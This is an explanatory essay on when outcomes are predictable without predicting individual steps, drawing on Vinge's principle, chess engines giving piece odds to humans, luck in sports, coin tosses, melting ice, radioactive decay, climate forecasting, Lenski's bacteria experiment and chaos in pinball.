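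Whether an agent's steps are unpredictable depends on the observer. The essay *Vingean agency* describes a case in which Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't work out what she will do, so he reasons from her goals. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. If he later becomes able to calculate all her actions, he no longer needs to think about what she wants. One commenter saw no problem in this, since the same is true of every useful simplification. A powerful enough computer could predict that a helium balloon will rise by adding up the forces from all the molecules, but density is still a good way to predict it. The essay itself points out that someone who knows how ants find the food in a house will usually save effort by just assuming that they will find it.

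The move probabilities are enough to predict how RandomBlue will do. One could let it play thousands of games and count its wins without assuming it has a goal. The same is true of a machine that a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed as a simpler version of pinball, in which a ball falls through a set of tubes and goes left or right at random at each fork. If the ball passes ten forks with even chances at each, it will go right four, five or six times in about 66% of drops. That figure follows from the fork probabilities alone, so assuming that the ball is trying to reach the middle would not improve the prediction.

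Someone could try the same method on Deep Blue by simulating thousands of games, drawing its moves from the probabilities a weak player assigns to them. The simulation would predict that Deep Blue loses, because RandomBlue would be playing the simulated games.

### Vinge's principle

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident about the result. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, his editor, John Campbell, sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

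Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives an argument for why the individual moves are uncertain. If a weaker player could predict every move Deep Blue would make, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves, so they would not be weaker. Therefore, in any game too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict all the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

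The argument rules out predicting every move, but many moves may still be predictable. *Matilda* tested Maia-3 on games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, after removing the accounts of known chess programs and suspected cheats. Maia-3 predicted 60.1% of their moves in blitz games. The move they played was among its 16 most likely candidates 99.7% of the time.

The moves also did not become much harder to predict as the players became stronger. In a test that included slightly slower games as well, Maia-3 correctly predicted 62.9% of the moves of players rated 2700 to 2800, 59.8% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 61.1% for those above 3000. A rise of 300 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected points to a given opponent's by more than five. In these games, then, greater strength makes the result much more certain but the moves only slightly harder to predict. The players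 were strong humans, though, and Maia-3 had learned from millions of games, so a beginner predicting Deep Blue's moves would probably do much worse.

The same study also gives the principle some support. *Matilda* adds an engine's calculations to Maia-3's predictions. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on the blitz games of players rated above 3000, but made hardly any difference below 2800. To check that the engine was responsible, the researcher trained two versions that differed only in whether they used it, and the one without it gained almost nothing. The engine helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player had avoided it. In Go, the same method improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. It helped as much with professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with strong Go programs, as with games from 2025,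 so the professionals were probably not just repeating moves they had learned from machines. A program seems to need to do some of the best players' calculating to predict their moves.

But being stronger isn't enough to predict a weaker player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Stockfish that searched different distances ahead. The stronger versions were generally better at predicting people of almost every level, but none was a good model of how people at a particular level play. An engine searches for the best move, and predicting an amateur also requires knowing which mistakes the amateur will make.

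A reader of Arbital's article objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all its computations on paper. This is true in principle, so the article says only that people can't predict the moves without the aid of a machine. Zhang and colleagues note that programs like AlphaZero assess tens of thousands to millions of positions before each move. A person assessing one position a minute would need almost two years to get through a million. Anyone who finished the calculation could also play Deep Blue's move, so it is still true that someone who can predict a player's moves can play as well as that player. But the objection does show that the principle is about what a forecaster can work out in the time available.

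The principle fails in games so simple that the forecaster already knows the best play. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by taking one match, then answering each of the opponent's moves with enough matches to make the two turns total four. Any other move gives the opponent a chance to take over the winning position. A spectator who knows this rule can predict each of the first player's moves as soon as the opponent has moved, even if the first player is a superintelligent machine, because there is no better move.

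## What lets the weaker side escape defeat?

The chess forecasts so far have all been about games in which both players start with the same pieces, nothing depends on dice or cards, and one player on each side tries to win. Changing any of these conditions can save the weaker player from defeat without making them better at chess. People have experimented most with the starting pieces, because players have long used *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, to make lopsided contests worth playing.

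### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried odds games against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. A casual online player, titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives them about one chance in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

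titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so titotal started with 30% more. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

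The samples are small, but the change is far too large to be luck. On the Elo scale, the missing queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. It would be worth much less to a beginner. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without his queen, because titotal kept blundering pieces. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

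### A grandmaster with an extra knight

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, the reigning computer champion, which Kaufman had helped to create. Komodo started each game without one of its knights, and each player had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about 75% of the predictions before the match favoured the computer, including those of many grandmasters.

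Smerdon lost the first game after blundering away his extra piece in the opening. He then won the other five, one of them in 103 moves. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, he explains that he stopped looking for the strongest moves and tried above all to simplify the position. In one game he gave up a pawn to exchange queens. On the second day he played the Stonewall Dutch three times because it locks the centre with pawns and leaves few chances for tactics.

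Smerdon also tried to explain why so many people had guessed wrong. Komodo was rated about 900 points higher, which normally means scoring 99.5 points out of 100, but Smerdon had an extra knight, which normally wins the game. He suspected that most people thought about one of these advantages and forgot the other, since hardly anyone predicted a close match.

Measuring both advantages in rating points allowed a better forecast. If a knight is worth 1,000 points at this level, Smerdon was effectively 100 points ahead, with an expected score of 3.8 out of six. Kaufman forecast a 4–2 win for Smerdon.

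### The same handicap with a different engine

Four years later, another grandmaster lost heavily at the same odds and time limit. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports an unofficial online match in which a version of Leela Chess Zero played without a knight against Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Lenderman therefore scored 17% with the extra knight, compared with Smerdon's 83%. If the two men were equally strong, the difference between the engines was worth about 560 rating points, although matches of six and 18 games are too short to measure it precisely.

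Leela was not always good at this. In a comment under Smerdon's *Komodo vs Smerdon*, someone who had practised for the match, apparently Smerdon himself, wrote that then-recent versions of Leela were much weaker at odds chess than other engines. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that the ordinary networks played worse the more pieces were missing, especially bishops. Because they were trained on games with full sets of pieces, they evaluated some positions as if the missing bishop could still cover weak pawns.

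The developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose its moves as if the opponent were weaker. They then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kolby McGowan describes the training games in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion among the developers. One network always played a piece down against another that was trained to imitate people, such as Maia. After 100,000 to 500,000 games, the odds network had learned which positions people tend to misplay.

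The search also had to change. An engine like Leela examines a position by trying one line of play after another, and it more often tries moves that have worked well for the side playing them. This is a good way to find the best move against a perfect opponent. But a side that is a queen down loses to a perfect opponent whatever it does, so its best hope is a trap that a person might miss. After a few trials, the search still allows for the opponent falling into the trap, but after many it has found the correct reply and rates the trap as useless.

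Joshi (2025) measured this effect and proposed a remedy in *Search-contempt*. His program analyses its own moves in the usual way. For the opponent's moves, it adjusts how often it chooses each reply for only a small number of trials, then keeps those proportions fixed. The simulated opponent's replies therefore reflect a shallow search, while the program searches further ahead for its own moves. He tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

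| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, more calculation eventually made the program worse at winning. Joshi's change, which the Leela bots adopted in February 2025, raised their rating against people online by about 150 points.

The engines got opposite results without the same piece because Stockfish and Komodo looked for the move that loses least against the best reply, while the Leela bots looked for the move most likely to make a person go wrong. Familiarity with the starting position also mattered, as the trouble with bishops shows. A rating of 3549 from ordinary games doesn't measure skill at provoking human mistakes or familiarity with an unusual starting position, so it was a poor guide to how Stockfish would do without its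 queen.

By December 2025, a person needed to be close to an international master to break even with the queen-odds bot in *blitz*, games with only a few minutes per player, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the bot played without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played mostly by international masters with three minutes each, so he allowed an extra second per move. After that, only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead. He won by 20 to 14 despite a losing record on his first day.

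The bots' results online probably exaggerate their strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or move to harder odds once they win regularly, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. One commenter also reported resigning early because the games don't affect anyone's rating and the bot always accepts a rematch.

### Time to think

Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer game mainly helps the human. The best test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. Against humans with an average rating of 2166, that score is what a player rated 2321 would be expected to achieve.

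In blitz, Leela had done far better against far stronger opponents. With the same rook missing, it scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. The difference of roughly 600 points from its Jerusalem result is Leela Chess Zero's estimate of what the longer time limit was worth to the humans. Most of Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from deep tactics that a master can usually see with enough time. It kept the positions so complicated that most players eventually missed something or ran short of time. The five players who beat it found ways to simplify the positions, much as Smerdon had.

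They also had to play extremely well. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match an engine's choices. Nobody beat Leela with less than 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%. A single serious mistake often let Leela make the game close, and smaller mistakes then decided it.

In the report of the event, Kaufman estimates that the break-even rating at this time limit is about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds, plus 100 points if the humans have only 45 minutes. He suspects it is about 2000 for two missing knights, although Leela did worse than that in Jerusalem, with one win, three draws and one loss. Leela played only two slow knight-odds games in Jerusalem and won both, so the knight-odds estimate rests on very little slow play.

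### Chance

An extra queen helps the weaker player in every game, but chance helps only in some. *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, by Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, examines how often favourites lose in sport, using more than 300,000 league games played up to 2005. The favourite was the team with the better record at the time of the game, and a tie counted as half an upset.

| League | Upsets |
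|---|---|
| English top-division football | 45.2% |
| Major League Baseball | 44.1% |
| National Hockey League | 41.4% |
| National Basketball Association | 36.5% |
| National Football League | 36.4% |

A spectator who always backed the favourite would have done only slightly better than a coin toss in English football. But this doesn't show that football is mostly luck, because upsets are also common when the teams are about equally good. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tried to separate the two explanations. They imagined that a coin toss decides a fraction α of all games and that skill decides the rest. The stronger side's chance of winning is then

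α/2 + (1 − α) × (its chance in a game of skill).

If the sides are closely matched, the second part is near one half and upsets are common even when α is zero. If α is above zero, even an infinitely good player loses a fraction α/2 of games. The researchers fitted this model to six sports and games, including Scrabble, and found no strong evidence that α was above zero in any of them, but they could not rule it out because close matching and luck produce similar results.

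Jerdee and Newman's estimates show how much it matters whether opponents are evenly matched. Leaving luck aside, the stronger of two typical opponents wins about 66% of the time in tournament Scrabble, 76% in online chess and 85% in men's international football. International football looks much more predictable than the English league, probably because national teams differ more in strength than clubs in the same division. Part of the difference arises because the estimates leave out draws.

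Poker is a clearer case of chance. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) calculated Elo ratings for players of many games and compared how widely the ratings spread. In a game of pure chance, everyone would have nearly the same rating. When they replaced 75% of real chess results with random ones, the spread of chess ratings matched that of poker. In such a mixture, someone who won every real game of chess would average only 62.5% of the points.

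A better poker player can still expect to come out ahead eventually. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) quotes an estimate that a player one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of winning most of about 100 games. That corresponds to winning roughly 54% of single games, and at that rate the better player would need about a thousand games to have a 99% chance of being ahead.

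Whether a favourite gets that many games depends on the format. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) compares leagues with knockout tournaments. Suppose the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning any match. In a knockout with 16 teams, the best team has to win four times in a row, which happens 13% of the time, and the worst team wins the tournament 2.6% of the time. In a large league where every team plays every other, the worst team has almost no chance of finishing first, but any of several top teams could.

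### Many players against one

Weaker players can also team up, which sometimes saves them from defeat. In 1999 Kasparov played White against a team of internet users from around the world, who voted on their moves. He won after 62 moves. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew a similar game. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team forced the draw by repeating the position three times. The pieces started on shuffled squares, which made memorised openings useless. The Independent reports that each side had 24 hours per move.

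Voting can remove many individual mistakes. If 101 people choose between a good move and a bad one, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a trap fools most of them for the same reason, the majority will fall into it however many people vote. People voting from home can also consult an engine. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) reports that the team also had advisers and that Carlsen gained only a small advantage, which he couldn't use. The draw is therefore weak evidence of how strong 143,000 amateurs would be on their own, and one game against each champion is not enough to estimate a rating for the crowd.

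### Playing for a draw

The crowd needed only to avoid losing, which is easier than winning. In Milvang's model, a player rated 100 points below the opponent avoids defeat slightly more than half the time, but a player rated 400 points below does so only about 15% of the time. These figures come from games in which most players were presumably trying to win, so someone who wanted only a draw might do somewhat better.

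It is easier to avoid defeat against the Leela bots than against most opponents. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows a draw by repetition, because it is set to play as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at those odds. Players in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, but a draw didn't help them win the prize. In Jerusalem, the weaker players tended to accept such draws, while the stronger ones played on.

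### How large a gap is enough?

Under the Elo formula, the stronger player in an ordinary game needs a rating lead of about 510 points for an expected score of at least 95%. If that player gives up a knight, the required lead rises to about 1,500 points against an international master and 1,100 against a player rated 1800, based on Kaufman's estimates of the knight's value. Between eight-year-olds, it is only about 560, because neither child can make much use of the knight.

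The Jerusalem results suggest that a handicap doesn't simply move the players along the usual curve, as these sums assume. Leela scored 68% in its 17 rook-odds games against titled players and 75% in its 14 against untitled players. The published performance ratings imply that the untitled players were about 270 points weaker on average, so the formula would have predicted a score of about 91% against them. The early draws explain part of the shortfall. Many of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings. Even so, a forecaster who knew the break-even rating and relied on the formula for everyone below it would have been too confident.

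Longer games also require a larger skill gap. An engine giving rook odds to a human needs about 600 more rating points to keep the same expected score if the human has an hour and a half instead of three minutes. But no gap is large enough if the game involves enough chance. If coin tosses decide more than a tenth of the results, even a perfect player will lose more than 5% of the time, so a forecaster can be 95% sure of the winner only over a series of games.

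## Which processes have predictable ends although nobody steers them?

Chance can let a weaker player win a single game, but its combined effect over many trials is predictable. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but anyone can estimate how many heads a thousand tosses will give, even though nothing steers the coins towards that number. We can also forecast the outcome for melting ice, radioactive atoms and the climate without following each step. The reasons differ from case to case, as does the information a forecaster needs.

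### Averages

In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 500. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from 500, is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8. Roughly 95% of the time, the total falls between 469 and 531, which is within about two standard deviations of 500. A forecaster still has an even chance of being wrong about each toss, and any particular list of 1,000 results has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

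The share of heads in fair coin tosses tends to get closer to one half as the tosses continue, a result called the *law of large numbers*. The 95% range for the share is 40% to 60% for 100 tosses, 46.9% to 53.1% for 1,000, and 49.9% to 50.1% for a million. The range for the number of heads widens from about 20 for 100 tosses to about 2,000 for a million, but much more slowly than the number of tosses grows.

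In a series of coin tosses, nothing corrects an early run of luck. If the first ten tosses all come up heads, the best forecast for the full thousand becomes 505 heads, because the remaining 990 tosses should split evenly. The early surplus remains but becomes a smaller share of the total, whereas steering would bring the count back toward 500.

The forecaster has to know the chance of heads on each toss. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) bases the finding in its title on 350,757 real flips. Suppose a coin lands on its starting side 51% of the time and always starts heads up. A thousand tosses then give 510 heads on average, well inside the range for a fair coin. A million tosses give about 510,000 heads, some 9,000 above the top of the range for a million fair tosses. Extra tosses don't correct a mistaken chance of heads, just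 as extra games don't correct a mistaken rating in a long chess match.

The tosses must also be largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are separate accidents, the insurer can expect between about 80 and 120 claims in 95% of years. If the houses instead all stand in one valley, where a flood destroys them all once a century, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer will receive none in most years and 10,000 in the year of the flood.

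Even a weak common influence can spoil the forecast. If every pair of coin tosses had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the share of heads in n tosses would be

¼ × [1/n + 0.01 × (1 − 1/n)].

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches 0.01. The 95% range for 1,000 tosses would widen to about 397 to 603, and however many tosses were made, the range for the share would not get much narrower than 40% to 60%. Dependence between tosses does far less harm if each toss influences only the next few, because distant tosses can still balance one another.

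### Settling

If someone drops 100 grams of ice at 0°C into a litre of water at 80°C in an insulated flask, the ice melts and the water ends up at about 65.5°C. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes about 4.2. The final temperature is the one at which the hot water has lost as much heat as the ice has gained.

The calculation leaves out nearly everything that happens in the flask, including which piece of ice melts first and where each molecule goes. The result is the same whether the ice starts as one block or a hundred splinters. The final state is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many different starting points.

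The starting point still matters in one respect, because the energy in the flask stays constant. A litre of water at 80°C can melt only about one kilogram of ice. With two kilograms, about half the ice remains and the mixture stays at 0°C. Predicting whether all the ice will melt therefore requires knowing roughly how much ice and hot water there is.

A chemical reaction settles in a similar way. Suppose molecules can switch between two forms, A and B. Each minute, 3% of the A molecules turn into B and 1% of the B molecules turn back. The numbers stop changing when 75% of the molecules are B, since 1% of 75 equals 3% of 25. If all the molecules start as A, 68.5% of them are B after one hour and 74.4% after two. If they all start as B, the figures are 77.2% and 75.2%. After two hours the difference between the two cases has almost gone, but each molecule still switches back and forth at unpredictable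 moments.

This process corrects deviations, unlike coin tosses. When there are too many A molecules, more molecules turn from A into B than from B into A. This resembles steering, but no molecule responds to the overall proportions. Each molecule is as likely to switch as before, and more A molecules switch because there are more of them.

Knowing where a system would settle doesn't tell the forecaster how long it will take. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet a diamond ring won't turn into graphite in its owner's lifetime. The carbon atoms would first have to break strong bonds, and at room temperature they almost never have the energy. The forecaster also has to know whether there is more than one attractor. A ball on a ridge will end up at the bottom of a valley, but a slight push can decide which valley.

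### States with no way out

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute. If it survives, it has the same chance of decaying in the minute after that, and so on. The chance that it survives a whole hour is therefore 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, so it is almost certain to decay within the hour.

It is hard to predict when the atom will decay. The best guess is the first minute, which is wrong half the time. The best guess for the exact second is right only about 1.1% of the time. Watching the atom doesn't help, because an atom that has lasted ten minutes is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

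The forecast works because the atom could decay in any minute and, once decayed, cannot change back. The forecaster needs to know both of these facts and how likely decay is each minute. If decayed atoms could recover at the same rate, the forecaster could say only that the atom had about an even chance of being decayed at the end of the hour.

We can be sure that something will happen and still have very little idea when. A gambler with $10 repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin against an opponent with unlimited money, and stops only when broke. The gambler is certain to go broke eventually, because a long enough game will include a run of bad luck that takes everything. But there is about an 8% chance that the gambler will still have money after 10,000 tosses, and the average time to ruin is infinite.

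Repeated chances don't always add up to certainty, either. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening in the first year, and the chance halves each year that it doesn't happen. There is then about a 29% chance that it never happens. Forecasting that something will eventually happen requires knowing that its chances don't shrink too quickly.

With many atoms, averaging makes the timing predictable too. Of a million atoms with a half-life of one minute, between 499,020 and 500,980 will remain after a minute in about 95% of cases. A forecaster can predict precisely how the whole sample will shrink over time but still can't say which atoms will be left.

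### Climate and weather

An attractor can also be a region in which a system never comes to rest. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates this with a small set of equations by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Over time, the model's state traces out two lobes and tends to stay in one or the other. Even if we can't predict which lobe it will be in later, we can rule out most of the states outside both.

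Forecasters of the real atmosphere also start with small errors in their estimate of today's weather, and these errors grow. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, put the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks and asked what remains predictable after that. He treated weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment, and climate as the statistics of many such states over a long period.

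Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. *Predictability of the first kind* concerns how the climate will change over time from its present state, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. *Predictability of the second kind* concerns how the climate would differ under other conditions. His example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A prediction of the second kind describes a change in the climate's statistics, so it doesn't depend on the order in which warm and cold days arrive.

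The seasons are a familiar example of an outside constraint. Nobody can predict the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next January, but we can predict that January will be colder than July, because the city receives much less sunlight in winter. Carbon dioxide also changes the planet's heat balance. Doubling the amount in the atmosphere reduces the heat escaping to space by about four watts per square metre, so the Earth warms until it again loses as much heat as it absorbs. If nothing else changed, about 1°C of warming would restore that balance.

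Other things do change, especially water vapour, ice and clouds, and together they add to the warming by an amount scientists can't calculate exactly. To estimate the total, the forecaster has to understand these responses, and better measurements of today's wind and temperature would hardly help.

Such an estimate is conditional on emissions, which atmospheric physics can't predict because they depend on people's economies, technologies and laws. Lorenz noted that a calculation for doubled carbon dioxide is a prediction of the actual future only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double. He thought people would want to know how the next century would differ from the present one, but might have to settle for the conditional answer. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, counts volcanoes and greenhouse emissions among the uncertainties and recommends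 treating forecasts as probability distributions.

The constraint may also allow more than one outcome. Lorenz called a system *transitive* if its rules lead to a single long-run climate and *intransitive* if they allow several, in which case chance may decide which one lasts. He did not know which description fits the Earth. Some very simple climate models have two steady states under the same conditions, one like an ice age and one like the present, so a forecaster using such a model can't predict the outcome from the conditions alone.

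A climate that tends to persist is easier to forecast from its present state. Lorenz thought one could almost certainly predict that the next ice age would not begin within a century. But persistence also makes the conditional question harder to answer with a simulation. A simulated century that happens to stay cold doesn't represent the climate as a whole, so the simulation must run longer than the cold spell. This was a serious obstacle in 1975, when the large global models ran at most about 100 times faster than real time, so simulating a century would have taken at least about a year.

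### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Natural selection combines several of these mechanisms. Mutations are random, but a large population has many of them, and those that help their carriers reproduce tend to spread. Biologists often picture a landscape in which each combination of genes is a location and its height is *fitness*, or success in reproducing. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If there is one peak, the population should end up near it, but if there are several, early chance events can determine which one it climbs.

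Richard Lenski began the best-known test of this, the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), in 1988. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes how he started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in separate flasks. Every day, he moved 1% of each into fresh liquid containing glucose, their main food. The bacteria go through six to seven generations a day, and the researchers regularly freeze samples they can revive later. The experiment moved to Texas in 2022, and the LTEE's *Return of the coli* reports that it resumed in Michigan on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations.

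All 12 populations of bacteria became fitter. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Fitness here means success in competition, because researchers measure it by growing two strains in the same flask and comparing their growth rates. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

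The gains were also predictable in size. Earlier researchers had fitted a curve to the first 50,000 generations, in which fitness relative to the ancestor after t generations is

(0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

The curve rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested it on nine populations, because the standard method no longer worked on the other three. Between 50,000 and 60,000 generations, average fitness rose by 2.7%, which was closer to the 1.7% predicted by the curve than to the 0.5% predicted by a rival curve that levels off. If the curve holds, the populations will be about 1.81 times as fit as their ancestor after 100,000 generations.

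The genetic steps varied much more. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report that many of the same genes changed in several populations, but rarely through the same mutation. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. Someone who knew the conditions in the flasks could have predicted the rise in fitness and perhaps some of the genes involved, but not the specific mutations.

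After about 31,000 generations, one population began to live on citrate, which is also in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Its numbers grew so much that the liquid became visibly cloudier. The other 11 populations had citrate in their liquid too, but as of early 2025 none had begun to live on it.

Blount and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether citrate use came from a rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Researchers revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier changes had apparently made it more likely. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* adds that a weak ability to use citrate can arise at any time, but becomes useful only if the bacteria that have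 it survive long enough to gain a second mutation. Early on, bacteria with highly advantageous mutations for growth on glucose would have outcompeted them.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the result depended on such accidents. When they grew another strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Citrate users also appeared within two weeks when the researchers used Lenski's method but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. Minnich and Hovde think all 12 flasks would probably have changed quickly if Lenski had started with this strain, which lacks a genetic defect found in his. Lenski and others reply that these results are irrelevant to what happened under the original conditions.

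The two sets of results are compatible. A forecaster can predict that citrate use will appear in the other strain under strong selection for it. Under daily transfers, it appeared in one of 12 populations of Lenski's strain, which is too few to predict confidently that it will appear in any particular flask.

### Replaying the history of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised the same question about evolution as a whole. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding and replaying the history of life, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear, even in a million replays. Blount and colleagues point out that he sometimes described the replay as starting from exactly the same conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. Lenski's 12 flasks come closer to the version with identical starts, and they show that random mutations alone can produce different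 outcomes.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, believes that few biological solutions work well and that evolution repeatedly produces them. He calls evolution "remarkably predictable" in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010). His evidence is *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia have independently adapted to burrows, trees and fast streams in similar ways.

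He accepts that citrate use in Lenski's flask depended on chance events, but thinks this matters little in the wider history of life. Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. On this view, it was hard to predict which of the 12 flasks would produce citrate users, but easy to predict that some bacteria somewhere would use citrate.

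Part of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to define the outcome. Foote, reviewing a book by Conway Morris, gives the example of *Conus*, a genus of predatory sea snails. A replay of evolution might not produce *Conus* again, but it would probably produce predators on the sea floor. Gould could accept this and still be right that *Homo sapiens* would be unlikely to evolve again.

But a broad definition doesn't show how often evolution repeats itself. Conway Morris can list many cases of convergence, but the list leaves out lineages that faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Blount and colleagues say it is difficult to measure how common convergence is in nature. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers know how many populations they started with.

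In one such experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and grew them on a different sugar, maltose. At first, the populations differed greatly in how well they competed on maltose. After 1,000 generations, most differences had disappeared, much as the two starting mixtures of A and B molecules ended up nearly the same.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that evolution often repeats itself among close relatives, especially in overall fitness. The longer two lineages have evolved apart, the less likely they are to evolve the same solution. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs from dead wood, but woodpeckers dig them out with their beaks and the aye-aye pulls them out with a finger.

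## When does uncertainty about the steps spread to the outcome?

We can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without predicting its bounces. The number of points it will score on the way is much harder to predict, because the score depends on the bounces. An outcome forecast fails when small differences along the path grow instead of cancelling out, or when a single event outweighs all the others. Even a forecaster who knows the starting point and the rules exactly can fail if the only way to find the answer is to run the process.

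### Errors that grow

*Chaos* is the growth of tiny differences in the starting state into large differences later, in a system that follows fixed rules. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by ε₀, the error after a time t is roughly

ε₀e^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. This holds only while the error is small, because two states of a system can't differ by more than its full range. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit Δ, it lasts for a time

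T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, that is about ten days. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement in precision.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023, AI Impacts) calculates how fast a small error grows as a ball bounces between three round disks near the top of a pinball table. To keep the geometry simple, the table is flat and frictionless. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the disks are at least L = 5 cm apart. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of where we expected, it meets the surface at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

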